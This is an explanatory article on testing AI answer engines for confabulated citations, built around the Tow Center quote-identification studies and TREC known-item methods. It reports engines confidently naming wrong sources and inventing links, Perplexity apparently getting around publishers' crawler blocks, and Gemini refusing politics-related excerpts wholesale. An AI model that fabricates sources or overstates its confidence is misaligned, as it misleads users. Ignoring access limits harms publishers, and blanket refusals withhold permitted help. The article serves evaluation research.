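# Using simple search baselines to expose confabulation in AI answer engines

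## What answer engines do and why a search baseline helps

An AI answer engine uses a language model to search the web, write an answer and cite its sources. Examples include ChatGPT's search mode, Perplexity and Google's Gemini with search switched on. One way to test the citations is to give the engine a task that an ordinary search engine already solves and see whether it does as well.

*How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), a study from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, tested whether ChatGPT could identify the sources of passages copied from news articles. The researchers used only passages that, when pasted into Google or Bing, returned the source article in the first three results. One passage came from a Washington Post article published on October 8, 2024. When asked for its source, ChatGPT attributed it to the New York Times, with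 a wrong date and no link. When the researchers repeated the question, ChatGPT gave the right newspaper, article and date, with a working link.

A conventional search engine matches words and typically shows the matches in bold, or a message that there are no results, so the user can see whether the search worked. An answer engine takes several further steps, and its answer looks much the same whether or not those steps went well.

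### From question to cited answer

According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, the model determines when to search, the system runs the searches and returns the results, sometimes repeatedly, and the model writes a response with cited sources. Google describes much the same sequence for Gemini. To find errors, it helps to divide the process further, into six steps: deciding whether to search, writing queries, fetching pages, selecting passages, writing the answer and attaching citations.

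An answer engine must first decide whether to search, and models differ widely in how often they do. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Some of this difference comes from the standing instructions that a company gives its model. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, the number of prompts on which it searched fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times the number for GPT-5.3-chat. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, by Strauss, Yang and colleagues, examined about 14,000 logged conversations with search-enabled systems and found that Gemini wrote 34% of its responses, and GPT-4o 24%, without explicitly fetching any page. Many questions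 need no search, but a request to identify a quotation nearly always does, because the article it comes from may be newer than the model's training data.

Next the engine writes its queries. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and it may draw on saved facts about the user in doing so. Amani and colleagues found that nearly 80% of user prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the resulting queries had fewer than 10 to 15. This shortening is probably harmless for most questions, but finding a quotation depends on its exact wording, and a query that keeps only the subject will tend to bring up other articles on that subject.

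Fetching depends on the search index behind the engine. In real conversations that users donated to the same study, the index returned about 5 links per query for DeepSeek and 14 for ChatGPT. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's. A page can also appear in the results but yield no usable text. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 949 pairs of pages where an engine had retrieved both for a query but cited only one. It attributed 23.6% of the non-citations to technical faults, such as text that appears only after a script has run, a site that refuses access, or an article buried in menus and boilerplate.

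A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the system next cuts pages short or filters them. Recent versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write and run code that discards irrelevant results before they reach the model. Such a filter can also discard the passage that mattered. Another risk is a page on the right subject but about the wrong case. Tian and colleagues give the example of a query about American tax deadlines that returns a page of British ones. If the engine doesn't detect the mismatch, the user gets British dates with a working link. Mismatches between page and query made up 65.5% of their cases, and in those cases the engine had cited a better page instead.

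The model writes its answer using both the pages it has fetched and information from its training. Amani and colleagues split responses into single claims and checked each against the pages the search returned. At least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support in any of those pages. A language model rated claims for factual accuracy on a five-point scale. The unsupported claims averaged 2.84, compared with 3.47 for claims in ChatGPT's responses that the adjacent citation supported.

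The last step is to attach the citations, which an engine can omit, put on the wrong sentence or invent. Omissions are common. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims relied on pages that the search had returned but the response never cited. Invention is rarer. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten search models and research agents. Between 3% and 13% of the links did not open and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of past web pages, so they had probably never existed. Amani and colleagues, who sorted links in a similar way, found only 1% to 2%. The two results are compatible, because the 13% came from a Gemini research agent that produced 113 links per query, while the lower figure comes mostly from everyday chats. Most links do open,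 but one that leads to the wrong article is harder to catch, because a program that only checks whether links work will pass it.

### Citations before, during and after writing

Answer engines can choose their citations before, during or after writing the answer. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and found that the most common design, used in 73 of them, retrieves pages before the model writes and gives them to the model as context. This does not by itself produce citations, so the designer has to add a mechanism for them. Some systems choose their sources before writing. Cohere's Command-R+ model first predicts which of the retrieved pages are relevant, then which ones it will cite, and then writes the answer. Other systems produce citation markers as they write the text, and some of these pause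 partway through to search again. A third design writes the whole answer first and then looks for pages to support it.

The order matters because it limits where an error can come from. If the engine picks its sources first, a wrong citation will often trace back to a wrong page among the results. If it adds citation markers as it writes, it chooses each one based on the text so far and can attach a good page to the wrong sentence. If it adds them afterwards, the answer may have come entirely from memory, and the engine then searches for support for what it has already written. For the Washington Post passage, this last kind of engine might well search for a Times article on the same subject if it had already written "New York Times".

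In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing while writing with citing afterwards, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On a fact-checking dataset, the best method that cited while writing scored 94% for citation correctness but supplied only 27% of the sources it should have. Citing afterwards scored 75% for correctness and supplied 74% of the sources. Across all the datasets, human checkers found citations that were fabricated or came from outside the reference collection in 41% of the responses written with citations and 37% of those with citations added afterwards. Giving the model retrieved documents improved the citations more than any other change they tried.

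Even when an answer engine retrieves pages before writing its answer, the model may not have relied on them. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, took short phrases from Command-R+'s answers, such as an actor's name, added them to other pages and ran the questions again. The model cited the altered page in 12% of cases when the page was random, and in 57% when it was one the model had earlier judged relevant but not cited. The 57% is harder to interpret, because a relevant page with the missing name added may come close to supporting the answer. The random pages gave no support, and the model seems to have cited them because they contained a matching phrase.

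AI companies publish little about which of these designs their engines use, so a tester usually has to work from the finished answer and whatever record of searches the product shows.

### Terms, and two different questions

Attribution means naming the source of a statement or quotation, usually with a link. ChatGPT correctly attributed the Washington Post passage in its second answer.

Confabulation means asserting a specific source or fact that nothing the system retrieved supports. For example, an engine might attribute a passage to a newspaper article, with a headline and date, when no page it fetched contains that passage. The term is broader than the "hallucinated" links that Rao and colleagues counted, because a confabulated source may be a real article with a working address.

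Retrieval failure means that the system did not fetch the right page. This happens when an engine names a company's former chief executive as the current one without searching, or when it searches and gets back only old profiles. Retrieval failure and confabulation often occur together, but an engine can miss the page without confabulating if it reports that it didn't find it.

Source substitution means answering from a retrieved page that is related to the right one instead of from the right one. For example, when the Tow Center's researchers asked ChatGPT about a passage from an MIT Technology Review article, it cited Government Technology, a website that had republished the article.

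An answer engine abstains when it declines to answer or says that it did not find the source. "I couldn't locate the exact article" is an abstention if the engine does not then present a guess as fact.

Real answers do not always fit under one term. The Orlando Sentinel printed a letter to the editor on November 19, 2024, and ChatGPT attributed a passage from it to a Time article published ten days earlier. The search may have returned the Time article because it covered a similar subject, and the model cited it, or the search may have returned nothing useful and the model supplied a plausible title. Readers cannot tell which happened from the answer alone, so further tests are needed.

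People can also easily confuse whether a citation names the right source with whether the cited page supports the claim. When the Tow Center's researchers asked ChatGPT about a passage from a New York Times investigation of an endangered whale species, it cited DMS Retail, a site that had plagiarised the whole article. The page supports the quotation because it contains the passage, but it is the wrong source. An engine can also cite the right article and misreport its contents. Wallat and colleagues use "correctness" for whether the page supports the claim, and add a third question, whether the model really used the page it cites. A comparison with simple search mainly tests whether the engine names the right source, because the tester knows that source in advance. Someone has to read the page to find out whether it supports the claim.

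### Why compare with simple search

Suppose a user asks an engine who first proposed an idea, and it names the wrong paper. The right paper may exist only in print or describe the idea in different words, or specialists may disagree about who deserves the credit. A careful librarian could have made the same mistake, so the wrong answer reveals little about the engine.

A tester can remove most of this ambiguity by choosing the answer first. The tester takes a passage from a known article and asks the answer engine for its source. Researchers in information retrieval call this a known-item task, a search whose single correct target is fixed in advance. The tester then pastes the same passage into an ordinary search engine. If the article appears in the first few results, the page exists, at least one search index includes it, and finding it took no skill. This second search is the search baseline,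 a simple method that uses no language model and is run on the same items as the answer engine.

If a simple search can find an article, an engine with its own search tool should either find it or say that it did not. If the engine confidently names something else, the difficulty of the task is no excuse. The Tow Center's researchers reasoned this way in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, which extended their earlier work to eight engines. They chose a task "easily accomplished via a traditional search engine" and expected the engines to decline or express doubt when they could not determine the answer. Instead, the engines answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly.

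The baseline gap is the share of items the search baseline gets right minus the share the answer engine gets right. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, made a similar comparison, except that a language model wrote the answers on both sides. The current version reports runs from August 2026 on 288 questions about facts that had recently changed, such as who now runs a company, all chosen so that one or two standard search results would contain the answer. With their built-in search, four models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered 61% to 71% correctly. When a fixed program ran a Google search instead and gave the same models a summary of the top two results, they answered 85% to 91% correctly. The gap was between 19 and 25 percentage points, depending on the model. The models did well once they had the Google results, so inability to write the answer cannot explain most of the gap. Part of the explanation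 is that the models skipped the search on roughly 6% to 12% of the questions and got every one of those wrong. Kale treats the result as a comparison of two whole systems and does not claim that it isolates the quality of the search.

This argument is limited because some answer engines may be unable to reach a page that a search engine can find. The New York Times, for instance, blocked OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that collect pages for its index, but remained findable through Google. Lack of access excuses an engine's failure to find an article, but not its confident naming of a different source, because it could still have said that it had not found the article.

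## The Tow Center tests of quote identification

The Tow Center published two tests of this kind on commercial products. The first, in November 2024, covered ChatGPT's search mode about a month after OpenAI released it. The second, in March 2025, covered eight engines from six companies. In both tests, wrong answers outnumbered right ones, and only one of the engines declined more questions than it answered. AI companies have since replaced many of the models behind these products, so the scores are out of date. The design is still useful because it is easy to copy and its weaknesses show what a better test needs.

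### ChatGPT search, November 2024

The researchers selected 20 news publishers at random and took one quotation from each of ten articles per publisher, 200 in all. Some of the publishers had licensing deals with OpenAI, some were suing it, and others had no connection to it. Forty of the quotations came from publishers that had blocked ChatGPT's search crawler. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right publisher, date and link.

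ChatGPT got 153 of the 200 partly or entirely wrong. Indie Hackers' *ChatGPT Search misattributes news sources nearly half the time*, a news report on the study, gives the breakdown as 47 correct, 58 partially correct and 95 completely incorrect. Only seven answers expressed any doubt, such as by using the word "might" or saying that ChatGPT could not locate the article. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), a paper on how AI search affects human judgement, puts the number of "confidently wrong" answers at 146, or 73%. That equals the 153 wrong answers minus the seven hedged ones, so it is slightly too low if any of the hedged answers was correct.

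Blocked crawlers explain only a small part of ChatGPT's failures. Even if it failed on all 40 quotations from publishers that had blocked its crawlers, it must also have failed on at least 113 of the other 160, or 71%.

More than a third of the answers contained a wrong citation, as when ChatGPT attributed the Orlando Sentinel letter to a Time article. According to Indie Hackers, ChatGPT also dated the Time article November 15 instead of November 9. An engine that copied its details from a fetched page would be less likely to get the date wrong, so part of the answer may have come from somewhere else. This is weak evidence, since news pages often carry more than one date.

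The researchers called these initial tests and said that establishing the true frequency of errors would take more rigorous experiments.

### Eight engines, March 2025

Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) announced the second study in *Tow Center's Latest Report on AI Search Engines*. They wanted to know how well AI search tools find and cite news, and what the tools do when they cannot. In February 2025, they tested ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and xAI's Grok 2 and a beta release of Grok 3.

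The researchers again chose 20 publishers, picked ten articles from each at random and selected an excerpt from each article by hand. This time they kept an excerpt only if Google returned its source in the first three results. They gave every excerpt to every engine, for a total of 1,600 queries. Each query asked for the article's headline, original publisher, publication date and web address.

The researchers graded the answers by hand on three points: whether the engine had found the right article, the right publisher and the right address. They did not grade the date separately, as they had in November. Each response received one of six labels:

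- Correct: all three points were right.
- Correct but incomplete: some points were right, but information was missing.
- Partially incorrect: some points were right and others wrong.
- Completely incorrect: all three points were wrong or missing.
- Not provided: the engine gave no information.
- Crawler blocked: the publisher disallows the engine's crawler.

Five of the six labels describe the answer, but "crawler blocked" describes the publisher. The labels can overlap because an engine can still answer a question about a blocked publisher, correctly or incorrectly, and the researchers do not explain how they handled such cases. The "partially incorrect" label covers errors of very different severity. It would apply both to an answer that gives the right article with a dead link and to one that gives the right newspaper but the wrong article.

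Overall, the engines answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. TechSpot, a technology news site, published further counts for ChatGPT and Copilot, and the table combines them with the Tow Center's counts.

| Engine | Results on 200 queries |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 37% wrong |
| Perplexity Pro | More right answers than Perplexity, but a higher error rate |
| ChatGPT Search | 134 wrong; 28% completely correct; 15 answers hedged; none declined |
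| DeepSeek Search | 115 excerpts attributed to the wrong source |
| Copilot | 104 declined; 16 completely correct, 14 partially correct, 66 completely incorrect |
| Gemini | One completely correct answer; more than half of responses cited fabricated or broken links |
| Grok 2 | Fewer right answers than Grok 3; often linked to a publisher's homepage |
| Grok 3 | 94% wrong; 154 links led to error pages |

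An answer graded as wrong may still have named the right article. TechSpot reports that 57% of ChatGPT's answers, or about 114, were completely incorrect, so the other 20 or so of its 134 wrong answers must have been partially incorrect. Grok 3 often gave a fabricated link even when it identified the article correctly, so its 94% error rate overstates how often it named the wrong article, though the published figures do not show by how much. *The Rise of AI Search* summarises the study as finding that AI search engines cite incorrect news sources 60% of the time, which is a stronger claim than the grades support for the same reason.

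Links to error pages are the clearest sign of confabulation in either study, because an engine cannot have fetched a page that never existed. But the researchers did not separate invented links from links that had stopped working. Grok 3's 154 out of 200 is far above the 3% to 13% of invented links that Rao and colleagues later found, though the questions were different and Grok 3 was still in beta.

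Refusals also make the error rates hard to compare. Copilot declined 104 questions and got 66 of the remaining 96 completely wrong. TechSpot divides by the 96 answers and calls Copilot roughly 70% inaccurate. Dividing by all 200 queries gives 33%, or 40% if partially correct answers count as errors. Both figures are close to Perplexity's 37%, but Copilot was completely correct on only 8% of the queries, so a user would have had little reason to choose it for this task.

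The paid products Perplexity Pro ($20 a month) and Grok 3 ($40 a month) gave more right answers than their free counterparts. They also gave more wrong ones, mainly because they more often gave a definite answer when they could have declined. Grok's improvement was small. Grok 3 got 94% of its answers wrong, so it was right on at most 12 of the 200 excerpts, and Grok 2 was right on fewer.

### Blocked, licensed and republished articles

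A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers should not visit, but compliance is voluntary. Five of the eight engines used crawlers whose names were public, so publishers could block them by name. The crawlers behind DeepSeek and the two versions of Grok were not publicly known.

The researchers expected engines to answer correctly when a publisher allowed their crawlers and to decline when it blocked them. But the engines sometimes failed to identify excerpts from publishers that allowed their crawlers, and sometimes correctly identified excerpts from publishers that blocked them. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from articles it should not have been able to reach. The free version of Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from paywalled National Geographic articles, although National Geographic blocked Perplexity's crawlers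 and had no agreement with Perplexity.

Perplexity has said that it respects robots.txt. The Tow Center's researchers concluded that it may have disregarded National Geographic's instructions, and they cited earlier reports of the same behaviour by Wired and the developer Robb Knight. They also acknowledged that an engine could learn about a restricted article from public pages that refer to it. Perplexity's ten correct answers out of ten are unlikely to be luck, but they do not show whether it accessed the articles themselves or relied on such pages.

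Access to a publisher's site did not guarantee a correct answer either. Copilot uses the same crawler as Microsoft's Bing search engine, and none of the 20 publishers blocked it, yet Copilot declined more questions than any other engine. Ten publishers allowed Google's crawler for Gemini, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. Some of Gemini's refusals were unrelated to access. When an excerpt seemed to concern politics, Gemini replied that it could not help with elections and political figures and suggested trying Google Search. Such a refusal does not show whether the engine could have found the article, so a tester should count it separately from a report that the search failed.

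Licensing deals did not guarantee accurate identification. Time had agreements with both OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the most accurately identified publishers in the second study, but no engine from either company identified all of its excerpts. Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, told the researchers that the AI companies had not committed to being 100% accurate. ChatGPT identified only one of the San Francisco Chronicle's ten excerpts and gave no link for it, although the Chronicle allowed OpenAI's search crawler and its owner, Hearst, had an agreement with OpenAI. In the first study, ChatGPT also often cited the New York Post and The Atlantic inaccurately, although both had deals with OpenAI and admitted all its crawlers.

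Engines also cited copies of articles instead of the originals. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, yet Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies for three of the Tribune's ten excerpts, and the free version cited an unofficial copy for one. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, and ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article.

Because of these copies, declining to answer is not clearly the right response when a publisher blocks an engine. The engine may still be able to reach the passage on another site. The copies also make grading harder, because the cited page does contain the passage. The Tow Center counted an answer as fully correct only if it gave the original publisher's URL. That rule suits publishers, who want the credit and the visitors, but a reader who only wants to check a quotation may be satisfied with the Yahoo News page.

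### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI objected that misattribution was hard to address without the November study's data and methodology, which it accused the Tow Center of withholding. It also called the study an atypical test of its product. The researchers replied that they had described their methodology and observations to OpenAI but had not shared the data before publication. They then released the data publicly on GitHub. OpenAI was right that it lacked the data when it commented, but that objection no longer applied once the study was published.

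The objection about atypical use is stronger, because few people paste a paragraph into a chatbot and ask for its headline, publisher, date and web address. In the second study, the researchers conceded that their design may not reflect typical behaviour but defended it as a test of something that ordinary search does easily. An engine may also handle an unusual request differently. In 2026 a Perplexity spokesperson, explaining a wrong answer to a question about breaking news, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as likely fraud and had used less computation on it. Nobody has shown that this happened with the quotations, and it would not excuse a confident wrong answer. The objection mainly limits how far the error rates apply to other kinds of question.

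When the researchers asked for comment on the second study, OpenAI sent a statement nearly identical to its earlier one, saying it had improved citation accuracy and would keep improving its search results. Microsoft said it honours robots.txt. Neither company addressed the specific findings, and the other companies did not reply.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

The researchers used conventional search only to choose the excerpts. In the second study, they kept an excerpt only if Google returned its source in the first three results, so Google's score on those items is 100% by construction. This shows that every item was easy for at least one search engine, but not how much better Google is than an answer engine at finding quotations in general. The second test excluded any passage that an answer engine could find but Google could not, and neither study reports how many passages the researchers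 tried and rejected.

The choice of Google also affects Copilot's result. In the first study the researchers accepted quotations that worked in either Google or Bing, but in the second they checked only Google. Copilot shares its crawler with Bing, which may have ranked some of the articles low or left them out. Some of Copilot's 104 refusals may therefore have been accurate because the article was not in its results.

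Another problem is that the filter counts Google as correct if the right article is anywhere in its top three results, while an answer engine usually has to name a single source. Suppose Google placed the right article first for 150 of the 200 quotations and second or third for the other 50. It would pass the filter on all 200 but score 75% on its first result alone. ChatGPT was fully correct on 23.5% of the quotations in November 2024, so the baseline gap would be 51.5 percentage points instead of 76.5. These positions are invented because the researchers did not publish the real ones, but a tester who records them can compare Google's first result with the answer engine's single answer.

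An answer engine can also write out a web address that never existed. A search engine copies each address from its index, so it will not invent one, though the page may have moved since. The comparison should include this difference because users of answer engines face that risk.

In the second study, the researchers gave each excerpt to each engine only once. They warned that repeating the queries would very likely produce different outputs. An answer can even change from wrong to right, as ChatGPT's did for the Washington Post passage in the first study. This variation affects the results for single publishers most. With ten excerpts per publisher, one changed answer moves a publisher's score by ten percentage points. Over 200 excerpts, it moves an engine's score by half a point, and changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. The difference between Perplexity's 37% and Grok 3's 94%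 is too large for this variation to explain, but small differences between engines could easily be chance.

Finally, the researchers saw only the finished answers, with no record of whether an engine had searched, what queries it had written or which pages had come back. They attributed the variation in ChatGPT's answers to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), by the same two researchers as the second study, describes another possible cause, that an engine may search on one occasion and answer from its training data on another.

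The Tow Center's researchers give the example of a question that Wired asked ChatGPT in January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT replied that the capture had not happened. When the researchers asked the same question two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. They inferred that it was inconsistent about when to search, although news coverage had grown in the meantime, which could also explain the different answer. They noted that AI companies do not disclose how their systems determine when to search.

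If DeepSeek attributed an excerpt to the wrong article without searching, the remedy would be to make it search. If it searched but found only related articles, it would need better queries or a better index, and it would need to recognise that none of the pages contained the excerpt. The 115 misattributions probably include both kinds of error, but there is no way to tell them apart from the published results.

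### Later tests

The Tow Center's scores are for products as they stood in November 2024 and February 2025. ChatGPT's search mode ran on GPT-4o at the time of the first test, and by 2026 Amani and colleagues were studying GPT-5.3-chat. Quoting an error rate of 60% or 94% as a measure of current engines would therefore be misleading.

No later rerun of the test has turned up, from the Tow Center or any other group, so it is unknown how today's engines would score. Columbia Journalism Review, which published both studies, lists Chandrasekar's articles up to October 29, 2026. They cover subjects such as AI browsers, chatbot memory and licensing deals, and none has a title that indicates a repeat of the quotation test.

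The closest successor from the same researchers, *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (Columbia Journalism Review, August 2025), used photographs. According to a news agency report carried by RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, the researchers gave seven chatbots ten images that photojournalists had taken at news events, and all seven failed to identify the photos' provenance correctly. Tracing a photograph is a different task from matching a string of words, so this result does not show whether the engines had improved at finding quotations.

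A larger Canadian study tested whether models credit publishers in answers about the news, rather than whether they can trace a known passage to its source. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) asked four models about 2,267 events in Canadian news. The models' answers linked to Canadian news sites but rarely named the newsrooms that had done the reporting.

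## Building test items with one known answer

The Tow Center's researchers could grade answers by hand fairly quickly because they had chosen each article before asking about it. Search researchers have built tests this way since the 1990s. Their methods help with two problems the Tow Center did not solve: how to choose items so that the results apply beyond the sample, and how to include questions that an engine should decline.

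### Known-item search at TREC

Most of these methods come from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, a yearly evaluation of search systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. Every participating group gets the same documents and queries and returns ranked lists of results, which human assessors judge. Judging results for broad topics takes a lot of reading. Craswell and Hawking (2003), in *Overview of the TREC-2002 Web Track*, report that assessors judged 56,650 pages for 50 topics such as highway safety, and found 1,574 that met the criteria.

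A known-item task avoids most of that work. According to NIST's *Known Item Search Evaluation*, a slide from a talk about TREC, a system gets credit only for the target document, even if its other results are relevant. This rule suits a test of attribution because an article about the same event as the quoted article is still the wrong source.

Fixed targets also let researchers change one condition at a time. *The TREC-5 Confusion Track* (Kantor and Voorhees, 2000) describes a set of 49 known-item tasks on 55,600 documents. Participants searched a clean copy of the text and two copies with scanning errors in about 5% and 20% of the characters. The questions and targets stayed the same, so any drop in a system's performance on the damaged copies was due to the errors.

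In 2001, TREC applied the design to the web with a task called homepage finding. NIST's assessors wrote 145 short descriptions, such as "HKUST Computer Science Dept.", and each system had to find the matching home page in a collection of 1.69 million pages. NIST's *Web Homepage Finding Task* stresses that the page had to be at the right level, so the university's home page did not count as the department's. Matching words was often not enough. According to NIST's *Overview* of the 2001 web track, the best system that ignored both links and web addresses scored only half as well as the best system overall.

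In 2002 the organisers dropped the requirement that the target be a home page and called the new task named page finding. One of its 150 queries was "America's Century Farms", and the target was a government page about farms that had each been in one family for over 100 years. Eighteen of the queries turned out to have two or three correct addresses, because the same page can appear at more than one. The assessors only had to find these duplicates.

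Hawking and Craswell (2004), in *The Very Large Collection and Web Tracks*, distinguish these tasks from ordinary known-item search, in which a person wants to find a document they have seen before. Someone looking for a home page has often never visited it and only suspects that it exists. The paper's term for this is "suspected item search".

In a quotation test, the tester has seen the source article and can therefore grade the answer. A user who asks an answer engine about a quotation has usually not seen the article and may be wrong to think there is one. The engine has no advance information about whether the source exists, so a realistic test also needs some quotations with no source.

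### S@k and MRR

Two measures suit a task with a single target. S@k, or success at k, is the share of queries whose target appears in the first k results. MRR, or mean reciprocal rank, is the average over all queries of 1 divided by the target's rank, counting 0 when the target is absent.

Suppose a search engine runs four queries and returns the target at rank 1, at rank 2, not at all, and at rank 4. The calculation is:

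MRR = (1 + 1/2 + 0 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.4375

Two of the four targets are in the first three results, so S@3 is 0.5. S@1 is 0.25 and S@10 is 0.75.

S@k is easier to interpret because a reader can see what a score would mean for a user. In NIST's *Proceedings* for the 2001 web track, Wensi Xi and Edward Fox report that their system had the right home page in its first ten results for about 84% of the test queries, compared with 59% without machine learning. MRR accounts for the target's exact position, but changes near the top affect it most. Moving a target from second place to first adds 0.5 to that query's score, while moving it from tenth to ninth adds about 0.01.

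If an answer engine names only one source, that source is either the target or not, so the engine's S@1 and MRR both equal the share of items it gets right. A fair baseline gap therefore compares the engine's S@1 with the search baseline's S@1, whereas the Tow Center's filter checked only whether the target was in the top three results.

### Choosing pages and excerpts

Two tests built from scientific papers are useful models for choosing items because their makers recorded each decision. In both, a system must identify the paper cited in a passage after the citation has been removed. *CiteME* (Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2024) uses 130 passages selected by hand. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 299 passages from CiteAlign, its collection of 7,607 passages gathered by program.

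The tester should choose the target pages first and then take an excerpt from each. Starting from quotations would favour widely repeated ones, which are easier to find and which a model is more likely to have memorised. TREC's organisers selected the 2001 home pages at random. For news, the tester can draw articles at random from a publisher's full archive for a given period, because drawing from its front page or from search results would favour prominent stories.

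The number of pages per publisher also affects the result. The Tow Center took ten articles from each, which gives a small local paper the same weight as the New York Times. In CiteAlign, 52% of the passages come from one computer vision conference, so Choi and colleagues drew their test set equally from all five conferences. Equal numbers allow fair comparisons between publishers. If the tester wants to know how often an engine fails on a typical article, it is better to take more articles from publishers that publish more.

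Next the tester chooses an excerpt. Choosing by hand tends to favour striking sentences, but random selection produces many useless items. Press and colleagues examined 50 passages from each of four older, automatically built datasets and judged only 21% usable. Another 36.5% could have referred to more than one paper, 28.5% did not rest on a specific source, and 14% gave the answer away by including an author's name or part of a title. News articles have similar problems, such as a standard sentence that appears under every story or a passage that names its own newspaper. A reasonable compromise is to pick the position at random, reject excerpts by written rules, and report how many were rejected and why. Press and colleagues kept a passage only if at least two of their experts accepted it.

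The excerpt must also appear in only one article, which the tester can check by searching for it in quotation marks. A sentence from a politician's speech may appear in dozens of reports, all equally good answers. Excluding such sentences makes grading possible, but it probably also excludes many of the quotations that people most want to trace. The results then apply mainly to text that a journalist wrote for one article.

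Even a distinctive passage may have syndicated copies on other sites. The tester should list these copies when building the item, since some will disappear later, and decide separately how to grade answers that cite them. If a copy is missing from the list, a good answer that cites it can look wrong. These errors would hurt some engines more than others, because an engine whose index favours sites such as Yahoo News will cite copies more often.

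### Keeping memory out of the test

A model can sometimes name a passage's source without searching. Press and colleagues gave each candidate passage to OpenAI's GPT-4o five times, with no internet access, and threw out the 124 it could answer, nearly half of the total. The filter worked only for GPT-4o. A later OpenAI model, o1-preview, identified the sources of 38.7% of the remaining 130 passages without searching.

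It is safer to include pages published after the models finished training, so the tester needs to record the publication date of each target. CiteAlign's test passages come from papers published in 2025, but the papers they cite can be older, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have been trained on them. *ReCite* (2026), which describes another system for finding citations, raises the same concern about its own test, because the larger models its system was compared with had almost certainly been trained on the test papers.

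Recent pages may not be in a search index yet, and a developing story is surrounded by similar articles that an engine can confuse with the right one. A test using only last week's news would therefore be harder than most real requests. The tester can include both old and recent pages and report the results separately. Running the old items again with search switched off, as Press and colleagues did, shows how many the model can answer from memory.

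Finally, someone should check a sample of the finished items by hand. When Choi and colleagues checked 100 of theirs, ten had an error in the record of the target paper and one was unusable. They fixed the process and checked 100 new items, and 99 passed. Without the first check, errors in the items could have lowered even a perfect system's score by about a tenth.

### Why the test needs null items

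If every quotation in a test has a source, a refusal is never the right answer. Suppose two engines each identify the source of 60 out of 100 real quotations. For the other 40, Engine A names the wrong article and Engine B says it found nothing. Both score 60%. The tester can give B partial credit for admitting failure, but B still missed 40 articles it should have found.

Null items, which have no findable source, test whether an engine declines to answer instead of naming a wrong article. Suppose engines A and B each respond correctly to 60 of 100 items that do have a source. If the tester adds 50 null items, and A names an article for every one while B declines them all, A's score falls to 60 of 150, or 40%, and B's rises to 110 of 150, or 73%.

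Null items also help identify an engine that declines too readily. Copilot declined 104 of the 200 excerpts (52%) in the Tow Center's second test, although every excerpt had a source. If Copilot would decline 95% of null items, a refusal is useful evidence that no source exists, but if it would decline only 52% of them, a refusal is no evidence either way. The Tow Center's test contained no null items, so its results don't show how often Copilot would decline them.

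A tester can make a null item by inventing a passage in the style of a news article or by altering a real one, for example by changing the speaker, the place and the figure. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test that used alteration. The researchers put one false detail, such as the wrong person or date, into multiple-choice questions and added "insufficient information to answer" to the options. That option presents declining as an acceptable answer, which an open question about a quotation does not, so the two kinds of test may produce quite different refusal rates.

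Altered passages are probably harder for an answer engine than invented ones, because a search will bring up the original article and most of the words will match. They are also harder to grade. If only one word differs, the user has most likely misremembered, and naming the original is a helpful answer, so the tester should change enough that the original no longer supports the passage. Even then, an engine that names the original and points out the differences has answered well, and the tester should write grading rules that give credit for this before the test begins.

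A tester who controls the search tool can also take a real item and hide its target. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does something close to this. The system suggests one paper for a passage, then removes that paper from the search results and tries again. When only one paper fitted the passage and the system had already chosen it, the system sometimes declined to suggest another, but *CiteGuard* does not report how often. Hiding the target keeps the wording of the question identical in both versions, but a tester cannot hide a page from ChatGPT or Perplexity.

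### Confirming that a null item has no source

In a closed collection, a program can look for the passage in every document. On the open web nobody can prove that a passage appears nowhere. Hawking and Craswell explain that a crawler discovers pages by following links, so it misses pages that nothing links to, and that the web changes during the weeks a crawl takes. The tester can still make a mistake unlikely by taking these steps:

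- Keep a record of how each passage was written or altered. Two people are very unlikely to write the same 40 words independently, so this record is stronger evidence than a failed search.
- Search for the whole passage in at least two search engines, and then for its most unusual phrases in quotation marks.
- For an altered passage, check earlier versions of the article. If the newspaper issued a correction, the "false" figure may be the one it first printed.
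- Open every page that an engine cites for a null item and look for the passage there. If it is there, the item has a source after all and no longer belongs among the null items.
- Keep the passages offline until every engine has finished. Once the test data is public, the data file itself is a page that contains the passage.

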